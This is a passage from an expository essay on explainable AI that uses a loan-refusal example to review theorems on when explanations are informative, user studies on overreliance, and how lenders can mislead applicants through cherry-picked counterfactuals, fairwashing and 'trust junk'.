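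*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related result for much simpler functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to prevent attributions to individual features from describing a function correctly, but attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the altered version of Ana's rule, where postcode counts only if debt is above 10, an explanation could report that debt and postcode together lower her score by 14 points. SHAP has to split that into −9 and −5, although neither number matches what she would gain by changing that feature alone.

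### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation tells anyone something about the model that the output alone doesn't. Suppose Ana knows that the lender's model belongs to some class of functions, and that it gave her 8 points. She can exclude every function in the class that would have given her a different score, which leaves a set called F_predict. She then gets an explanation and excludes every function it doesn't fit, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain.

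Almost any explanation excludes something, so Günther and colleagues require more. Draw a random sample S of other applications and list all the combinations of scores that the remaining functions could give them. The explanation is informative if it makes this list shorter for some samples:

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

Here ⊊ means that everything on the first list is also on the second, and the second has at least one more item. If the explanation is uninformative, every combination of scores that was possible before Ana read it is still possible afterwards. Requiring ⊊ is stricter than requiring faithfulness. For example, "You were refused because your score was 8" is faithful to the model but rules out no combination of scores.

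Take an explanation that gives the slope of the score at Ana's income. It tells her that at an income of 30 the score is rising by one point per thousand. At least two curves fit this:

- **Straight:** score = income − 22
- **Bent:** score = income − 22 − (income − 30)² ÷ 4

| Income | Straight curve | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 31 | 9 | 8.75 |
| 34 | 12 | 8 |
| 37 | 15 | 2.75 |

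The curves have the same value and slope at 30, so Ana would get the same explanation from both. But an income of 37 gets her the loan on the straight curve and leaves her worse off than before on the bent one.

The general proof starts with any smooth curve that gives Ana 8 points and any finite list of other incomes. Changing the curve only in a tiny interval around 30 can give it the slope in her letter at 30 without changing her score or the score at any listed income. The slope in her letter therefore rules out no scores for those incomes. This holds even if the slope is known never to exceed some limit, because it can still change abruptly. The slope in her letter helps rule out scores only if there is also a limit on how fast the curve's slope can change.

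Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | No limit on the model's complexity | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Uninformative | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Uninformative for decision trees of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Uninformative for decision trees of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
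| Anchor with no exceptions | Informative | Nothing more |
| Any counterfactual | Uninformative | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope together with the counterfactual's score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | Informative | Nothing more |

SHAP fails because its values for Ana depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features vary continuously, nobody in a random sample will match her exactly on any feature. A deep enough tree can then give the sample any scores and still produce the same SHAP values for her. The theorem doesn't directly cover a model like Ana's, because a yes-or-no feature such as a flagged postcode isn't continuous.

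If an anchor such as "approve anyone with an income above 40" holds in 95% of cases, the exceptions could be any of the people it covers, including everyone in the sample. If it always holds, we know the decision for everyone it covers. Similarly, if we know the closest counterfactual to Ana's application, we know that every application closer to hers is also refused. An ordinary search for counterfactuals usually can't guarantee this.

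More explanations don't help where one is uninformative. A finite number of slopes, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals still leaves every combination of scores possible for other applicants, and the same is true of imperfect anchors that don't overlap. The definition of informative covers only what someone can exclude with certainty. A thousand letters from the same lender might make a strange model very unlikely without ruling it out, but Günther and colleagues leave reasoning about likelihood to future work.

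The positive results are modest too. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all about a small region, so an informative explanation could still be of no use to Ana.

### Real models are not arbitrary

The theorems show that an attribution doesn't rule out a model in which a raise from 30 to 31 lowers the score, but they don't show that anyone is likely to encounter one. Lenders train their models on real data, so such a model may be rare.

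Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanations could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise a model's output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They used neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

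These experiments weaken the reply, but one of them may be unfair to SHAP. To decide whether increasing a feature would help, the researchers checked whether its attribution was above a threshold. Ana's income has an attribution of −5, yet more income would raise her score. Someone who knew the comparison applicant's income could allow for this. The objection matters less for the sensitivity question, where the researchers used only the size of the attribution and SHAP still did badly. It doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every way of reading an attribution.

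Knowing the type of model may not help much either. A lender could truthfully tell Ana that it uses 500 decision trees, each at most six levels deep. A single tree combining them all could have a depth limit as high as 3,000 levels, which would hardly narrow anything down.

A tighter guarantee could help her a great deal. Suppose the lender told Ana the slope at her income and added that the slope never changes by more than 0.02 for each extra thousand. If her income rises by d thousand, her score can then differ from the straight curve by at most

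0.02 × d² ÷ 2

At an income of 37, the estimate could be off by up to 0.49, so her score would be between 14.51 and 15.49 and she might still fail. At 38, it could be off by up to 0.64, so her score would be at least 15.36 and she would be approved if nothing else changed. The bent curve is no longer possible, because its slope changes by 0.5 per thousand.

A counterfactual can be made more useful in the same way. "With an income of 50 you would have been approved" covers only one income. If the lender adds that she would have scored 28, and that the score never changes by more than one point per thousand of income, she can work out that every income from 37 to 63 would have passed. It would also help if the lender promised that more income never lowers the score, because every income above an approved one would then be approved too.

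Without such a guarantee, the surest method is to test the model directly by changing its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying enough different values will reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided there is a limit on how fast its output can change. If each independent trial has a 20% chance of revealing an effect, ten trials have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The number of trials needed grows very quickly if several features have to change together. In their example with ten features, it took roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. A lender could run that many tests on its own model, but an applicant who is allowed three tests could not.

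The lender would also have to confirm that its guarantee is true. Ana's lender could do this for income by reading its rule. For debt, it could promise a smooth score only up to 20, because the rule adds an extra penalty above that.

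## Do explanations inform people or only reassure them?

Even if everything in the lender's letter is true, Ana might learn nothing from it, or she might feel that she understands a decision she can neither predict nor challenge. Researchers study this by giving people explanations and recording what changes. In most of these experiments, nobody tries to mislead the participants, although the advice that comes with an explanation is sometimes wrong.

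### What the experiments measure

Five outcomes are common:

- satisfaction, or how good people say an explanation is
- trust, or how willing they say they are to rely on the system
- ability to predict the model, or whether they can tell what it will do with a new case
- task accuracy, or how often their own decisions are right
- appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong

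Researchers measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires but score the other three against a known answer, so satisfaction and trust can rise without the others. Someone may rate an explanation highly without checking it, because it is well written or because getting any reason at all feels considerate. To do better on the other three, she usually needs new information.

Some researchers still treat ratings as evidence that an explanation works. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection for trustworthy cardiac arrhythmia in medical IoT* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a program's explanations increased trust, and calls the results "a strong validation". But it also states that the survey isn't a clinical validation. Such a survey doesn't measure whether the cardiologists would have noticed a wrong output. Ratings may not match behaviour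 either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the AI's suggestions for treating sepsis.

Predicting a model's output is also different from spotting its mistakes, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out. Ana could learn to predict every score the lender's model produces without knowing whether the scores are right about who repays.

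Task accuracy needs some care too. For yes-or-no decisions, let a be the share of the system's advice that is right. Then

task accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

Someone who follows every recommendation from an 80%-accurate system will be right 80% of the time without ever recognising an error. People's accuracy can therefore rise just because they agree with the system more often. Researchers need to report how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice separately to show whether people can tell the difference.

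### Empty reasons

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tested how people respond to reasons that contain no information. A researcher asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. If the favour was small, "because I have to make copies" persuaded people about as well as a real reason. The empty reason didn't help with a bigger favour. A placebic explanation, named after the placebo, has the form of a reason but adds nothing to what the listener knows. If the lender told Ana that it refused her because her application didn't qualify, it would be giving her a placebic explanation.

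Results with software have been mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices, just as real explanations did. But in a study by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human.

In their own experiment, Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people equally into three groups. Participants practised choosing when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, and saw the best age after each choice. One group also got a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. Another got an informative one, for example that this person would live long and so should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone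 then took a test without help.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.52 years |

The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group. It also earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than the group with no explanations, but the difference in average error between those two groups could have been due to chance. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

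The placebic explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, so this experiment doesn't show that empty reasons reassure people. But it shows that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish empty explanations from useful ones. People who made smaller errors were also more satisfied with the session, so a good rating may partly reflect how well someone did.

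### Following advice more often, right or wrong

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people made better decisions when they saw an AI's prediction, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. Without a group that saw only the prediction, the explanation would have seemed to cause the improvement. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also included such a group, in a task about the fat content of meals. It concluded that neither people's ratings nor their ability to predict the AI's output is a good guide to how well they make decisions with its help.

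Other studies found that explanations made people accept advice more often, whether or not it was right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a written explanation of the advice.

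| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Task accuracy | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Explanations improved people's accuracy by about three percentage points, a statistically significant gain. The gain came from following the AI's correct advice more often. People became no better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it slightly less often, though that difference could have been chance. With or without explanations, people would have done better if they had followed the AI every time and been right 75% of the time.

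With explanations, people followed right advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. They may have become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the difference between these increases was too small for this experiment to establish that.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. People followed the advice more when these two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often when they disagreed.

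A loan officer who responded to explanations as these participants did would make fewer mistakes overall, but would be no more likely to reverse the model's decision when it had wrongly refused an applicant.

The same thing can happen with real decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied people screening proposals for a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts evaluated 48 proposals. AI recommendations improved the screening. Adding written reasons made the screeners follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions further.

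### Confidence without accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with one picture missing from a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage, and they earned more for correct answers.

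| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. Adding the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, which is close to pure reassurance. However, some of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think, because the explanation always came last and nobody got a third look at the puzzle without one.

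### Averages across many studies

Results vary so much between experiments that a meta-analysis, which combines many of them, is a better guide to the typical effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. In the used-car experiment, where the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

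Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they didn't report how they assigned people to groups. In studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation weren't statistically significant. Haag looked only at accuracy in classification tasks, so these figures don't show whether counterfactuals help applicants plan or contest a decision.

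An average close to zero can also hide benefits in some conditions and harm in others. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies using a stricter standard, comparing people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they also learned the right answer after each case, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the range of plausible values included zero.

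This makes sense, because someone who finds out when the AI was wrong can learn which explanations to distrust. But only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could account for the pattern.

### Trials with clinicians

Professionals might get more from explanations because they can check them against what they already know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive different kinds of help from a language model, or none. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw the model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw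 a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

The reasoning may not account for all of those 7.2 points. The model was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave only the diagnosis, so the group that saw the reasoning also got better advice. The reasoning still helped when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, but it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong. They note that this restriction also removed cases in which the AI's help mattered more.

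The reasoning didn't seem to make radiologists less critical. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. They did much worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, following a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time.

Other clinical studies found smaller gains or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%, but only 34 of them improved and 20 did worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no gain in accuracy over AI alone, although trust and confidence rose. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*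 reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase wasn't significant.

Explanations don't always reassure professionals, either. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations didn't significantly change health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

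### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests that the results are mixed because explanations rarely help people check whether an answer is right. If so, explanations should help most when checking is easy.

Cohen and colleagues' other experiments fit this idea. With the visual puzzles, written explanations brought no significant gain over the AI's answer alone. The researchers then gave 80 people reasoning questions about short texts from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six questions out of ten correctly.

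| | AI's answer alone | With the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Wrong advice replaced by the right answer | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Task accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, people got better at both parts of appropriate reliance and outperformed the AI, which was right 60% of the time. One likely reason is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, which is harder to do with a description of shapes. However, each group had only 20 people, and those who saw explanations still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

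Links to the underlying analysis can also make checking easier. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. With citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate, though these results are only ratings.

Letting people see the evidence may keep explanations from making them too trusting. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation, but neither kind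 changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts.

However, people with explanations checked less. Just over half of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of people without explanations. This did no measurable harm here, where the documents were one click away. But in a different task, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that an explanation written by a language model made people trust and rely on the AI more, and miss more of its errors, than they did with only the source document.

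An explanation also has to contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier studies, in which explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative. The re-analysis found that, in the positive-or-negative task, the explanations added hardly any useful information beyond what people could already work out.

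Explanations can also help people recognise the limits of their own judgement. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who had learned how an AI generally makes its predictions became better at judging their own ability. They then handed more tasks to the AI and chose them better. Among non-experts, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that explanations reduced errors in understanding radiology reports, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong.

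Ana can easily verify only the recorded facts in her letter. She can compare the income it lists with her payslip, but she would need access to the model to check a counterfactual.

### People whose own loan or treatment is at stake

Many of these experiments use crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay online. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, so such studies can show that an explanation raises confidence without improving decisions. They are less useful for predicting how large the effect would be for Ana.

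Ana's task differs from that of most participants, who decide whether to follow advice, as a loan officer or a doctor would. She has to work out what would change the decision, or find grounds to contest it. The Social Security experiment comes closer to her situation, because participants later had to work without help, using what they had learned. But they saw many cases and the right answer to each, while Ana may get one letter and not find out whether she understood it until she applies again.

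Ana also has more reason to pay attention than the participants in the used-car experiment, who got a fixed £2.50 whatever they decided. The photocopier study suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, but even then they may rely too much on a machine. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions that the AI got wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the AI less and admit ignorance more, though they still admitted it far less than people without AI. These experiments tested advice without varying explanations, and the sums were presumably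 much smaller than a loan, but they suggest that higher stakes would reduce overreliance on the AI without eliminating it.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers as they judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Written explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice, added several seconds per case and didn't significantly improve accuracy. The crowd workers followed wrong advice more often, while the tutors more often rejected correct advice, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

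Ana knows her own finances well, so she might notice a mistyped income sooner than a crowd worker would. Because she is not an expert on credit models, though, she might be just as likely as a crowd worker to believe a false explanation of how the model calculates her score.

A lender could randomly vary what its refusal letters explain, ask applicants what they would need to change to be approved, and check their answers against what would change the model's decision. It should also look at whether applicants find real errors in their records. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, because a reassuring letter could reduce complaints even when the refusals were wrong.

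## How an explanation can mislead, with or without intent

Complaints cost a lender money, so it may prefer a letter that reassures Ana to one that informs her. It wouldn't have to write anything false. For example, it could explain its refusal by comparing her with a neighbour whose application it approved.

| | Ana | Approved neighbour | Effect on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 36 | −6 |
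| Debt | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Postcode | flagged | flagged | 0 |
| Score | 8 | 18 | −10 |

The arithmetic is correct. Both of them live in the flagged postcode, so the postcode can't account for any of the difference between their scores. But Ana could easily take the zero to mean that her postcode didn't matter, although she would have got the loan without the flag.

The lender could also send her just one sentence: "With an income of 37 you would have been approved." That is true too, but it leaves out the postcode.

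Either letter misleads Ana if it leaves her believing that her postcode played no part. Whether the lender also deceived her depends on what its staff intended.

### What counts as deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, many philosophers hold that deceiving has to be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. They find the dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad. By that definition, a white object under a red light would deceive anyone who thought it was red. A woman who announces a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, would also deceive a man who assumes she means C. S. Lewis.

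On the traditional definition, you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. The attempt has to succeed, so if Ana sees through the comparison with her neighbour, the lender has only tried to deceive her.

Under the definition, people can deceive without saying anything false, either by staying silent or by paltering, the philosophers' term for stating a truth that implies something false. The encyclopedia's example of paltering is Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship", which was true of the present but which he intended people to apply to the past as well.

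Suppose two employees of the lender, Eva and Finn, handle applications identical to Ana's. Eva's software compares each applicant with the most similar approved customer, and she doesn't notice what this leaves out. Finn tries several comparisons and picks the neighbour because that makes the postcode look harmless. Both send the same table, which may mislead either applicant, but only Finn can be deceiving his, because deception requires intent.

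The traditional definition may be too narrow in one respect. The encyclopedia describes a case from van Fraassen in which Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If the bridge is dangerous, some philosophers say he has deceived her, even though he didn't believe it was dangerous. A lender could be in Michael's position if it bought a black-box model, never checked whether postcodes affected the scores, and assured Ana that her postcode hadn't affected hers. It seems right to call this deception, because otherwise a lender could avoid deceiving anyone by choosing not to check.

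### Between accident and deceit

Some writers on AI use "deception" more broadly, as Sullivan does for simplifications that fail her test. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) divides deceptive explanations into intentional ones and unintentional ones, which come from the limits of an explanation method or from human factors. Both sources appeared in Ana's case, where a search stopped at an income of 50 when 37 was enough and an adviser misread "−4". *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) similarly separates failures specific to the system from those specific to the user. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use "explainability pitfalls", the term in their paper's title, for harmful effects of explanations that arise although nobody meant to manipulate anyone.

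Tekkesinoglu's cases of intentionally misleading explanations involve fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Ana's lender would be fabricating an explanation if it blamed its decision on her renting, which its model doesn't use. It would be concealing information if it left out the postcode to avoid a complaint. Finn's search for a convenient comparison would probably count as manipulation.

Many real cases may be harder to classify. Suppose a third employee, Grace, discovers that the software's comparisons keep giving the postcode a zero. She leaves the settings alone because complaints have fallen. Nobody chose those settings to mislead people, but Grace now knows that they do and is happy with the result. Tekkesinoglu calls this a grey area, in which people wilfully ignore or exploit the known limits of a method. She proposes two scales to describe it, one for the degree of intent and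 one for what the person did.

An auditor would struggle to tell Grace from Eva because their letters would be identical. Comparing an applicant with a similar customer is a sensible method that many honest people might choose. Any evidence of what Grace knew would be in her emails.

For the applicant, Eva's letter is as bad as Finn's. Intent matters more for assigning blame and predicting what happens next. Eva would presumably fix the table once someone pointed out the problem, while Finn might look for another way to hide the postcode.

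### Why the lender may not want Ana to understand

Mittelstadt cites a suggestion by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who study human reasoning, that people give explanations mainly to persuade others rather than to find the truth. An organisation that wants people to trust it then has a reason to choose explanations that make it look trustworthy, whether or not they are the most accurate. Mittelstadt adds that pressure to explain can also affect the decisions, because an organisation may start to prefer actions that are easy to explain over those that are better for the person affected.

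Choosing which factors to mention is often enough to mislead people. In one of Mittelstadt's examples, an explanation of a law school's admissions model could highlight ethnicity, entrance exam results or average grades. A school that mentions only the grades might persuade a rejected applicant not to complain of discrimination.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the effect of these incentives depends on the setting. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when engineers debug their own model or a company develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A refused loan is an adversarial setting because the applicant may use the explanation to show that the lender discriminated. The lender, which usually writes the explanation itself, can foresee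 this and so has no incentive to reveal how its model really works.

Their argument against relying on post hoc explanations in such settings goes roughly as follows:

1. The law requires explanations partly so that people can contest decisions.
2. People who contest a decision have interests opposed to those of the organisation that explains it.
3. A single decision by a complex model has many possible post hoc explanations, and nothing determines which of them is the true one.
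4. The organisation can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and outsiders can't detect this.
5. So post hoc explanations can't do what the law wants from them.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings. The argument is convincing for contesting decisions, but it doesn't apply to everything Ana might want from an explanation. If she is willing to earn more or pay off debt, the lender gains nothing by giving her the wrong target and may gain a good customer by giving her the right one. But her interests and the lender's conflict over the postcode, so the lender has an incentive to send a letter that gives an accurate income figure and omits the postcode.

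Lenders that have an incentive to mislead don't necessarily act on it. American lenders break the law if they give false reasons, and many employees would refuse to write them. But the law protects less against true reasons that a lender chose for their effect.

### Cherry-picking counterfactuals

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented case. Alice asks Bob, who runs a lending model, why it rejected her. He finds several counterfactuals and tells her one of them, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. She never learns that the model would have accepted her the first time if she had been a man.

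Bob had said that he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible. By that rule, he should have given Alice the explanation about gender, which changes one feature, rather than the one he gave her, which changes two. His advice worked, though, so his explanation would count as good in a study that measured only whether applicants succeeded next time.

Their definition generalises this. Take every counterfactual that the lender's models and methods could produce for a given person, and rank them by the lender's measure of quality, with a fixed rule for ties. A counterfactual e counts as cherry-picked if the lender reports it and

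rank(e) > 1

This definition tests whether the lender followed its own rule, which isn't quite the same as whether it misled anyone. Ana's three counterfactuals, an income of 37, a debt of 5 and an unflagged postcode, each change one feature, so they tie under Bob's rule. If the lender always breaks ties in favour of income, its letter isn't cherry-picked, but it still leaves out the postcode. The definition can also classify a helpful choice as cherry-picking. This would happen if debt ranked first but the lender gave Ana the income figure because she had mentioned a coming raise. Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and don't try to settle whether it is fair.

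A lender can also choose its rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a model turns down a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. These are three of the changes that would have got her the loan:

| Change | Features changed | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Income of €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.50 |

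If the lender ranks the explanations by the number of features that change, the one that mentions gender comes first, but if it ranks them by distance, the one with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 comes first by a small margin. Both measures are standard. A lender that wants to keep gender out of the letter can look at the results, pick the second measure, and claim that it used that measure all along. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". Trying many explanations and reporting only a convenient one is also known as explanation hacking.

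Researchers call an explanation fairwashing when it is meant to make a model look fairer than it is, or has that effect. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people can do this by manipulating the explanation tools to hide discrimination, as well as by explaining selectively.

### How much an outsider can detect

Hinns and colleagues used a standard dataset of census records to test whether an auditor could catch Bob. This time Bob secretly avoided every counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had everything Bob disclosed: the model, the code, and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

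When Bob claimed to report the smallest overall change, the auditor reran Bob's search on ten people and found that some of his explanations weren't the smallest. When Bob claimed to change as few features as possible, there were many ties, and the auditor found no discrepancies among the same ten people. But for eight of the first 100 people, a different explanation fit Bob's own rule better.

With full access, the auditor therefore exposed Bob both times after checking enough cases. Full access would help less against a provider who tried many seeds or rules and disclosed only the most flattering combination, because the auditor could reproduce every explanation without knowing which other results the provider had seen and left out.

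Cherry-picking is much harder to detect if the auditor doesn't know the seeds. The researchers used a version of DiCE, a program that looks for counterfactuals by swapping in values from other people's records at random, and stops at the first change that reverses the decision. They made 100 comparisons between unrestricted searches and searches that had to avoid the sensitive features, each averaged across 500 people. In 25 of the comparisons, the restricted searches needed fewer changes, even though they had fewer features to change. An auditor who looked for unusually poor explanations would often miss the cherry-picking, because ordinary random variation was at least as large as its effect.

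Hinns and colleagues prove that rejected applicants who pool their letters can't detect cherry-picking from the letters alone if any model, method and measure is possible. They might still catch a lender that claims to use a simple model. For example, a model that just adds up weighted inputs couldn't accept only women below an income of €50,000 and only men above it, so letters that implied this pattern would contradict a lender's claim to use such a model.

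These results come from one main dataset and one family of search programs, so the figures could differ with others. But the problem of undisclosed alternatives doesn't depend on the dataset.

### Accurate information about an unfair model

A lender can also mislead people by telling them too much. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that makes a system seem more trustworthy without helping anyone judge it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested its effect with a deliberately outrageous model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

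The model was right 93.7% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most people in the data passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups and asked each person to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. This was the baseline. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this, plus short profiles of the three most similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's characteristics with other people's.

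All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so they did not show that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

| | Most information | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Mistaken agreement with the model | 89.3% | 75.3% |
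| Satisfaction score | 34.2 | 26.4 |

The group with the most information also trusted the model more than the baseline group did (25.3 against 16.8). On a seven-point scale, both groups with extra information rated the model's fairness across races at 4.8, against 3.9 in the baseline group. The groups' answers about gender bias, bias in general and ethics didn't differ significantly. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people wrote that they had noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

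The groups were small, and the added displays differed in content as well as quantity, so the experiment can't show whether the volume of information or the real exam results of similar candidates did more to impress people. It does show that checking every statement in an explanation for accuracy isn't enough. Ana's lender could add its model's accuracy, the size of its dataset and a chart of her income against the national average without telling her anything more about why it refused her.

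Correll and colleagues chose the displays to mislead. They warn that a designer could produce the same effect unintentionally, since people often recommend more detail and transparency as ways to build trust.

### Persuading people to take a longer route

Misleading explanations can also change what people choose. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who knows what people like in an explanation also knows how to deceive them. They turned Miller's findings about everyday explanation into tactics and tested these on 50 people.

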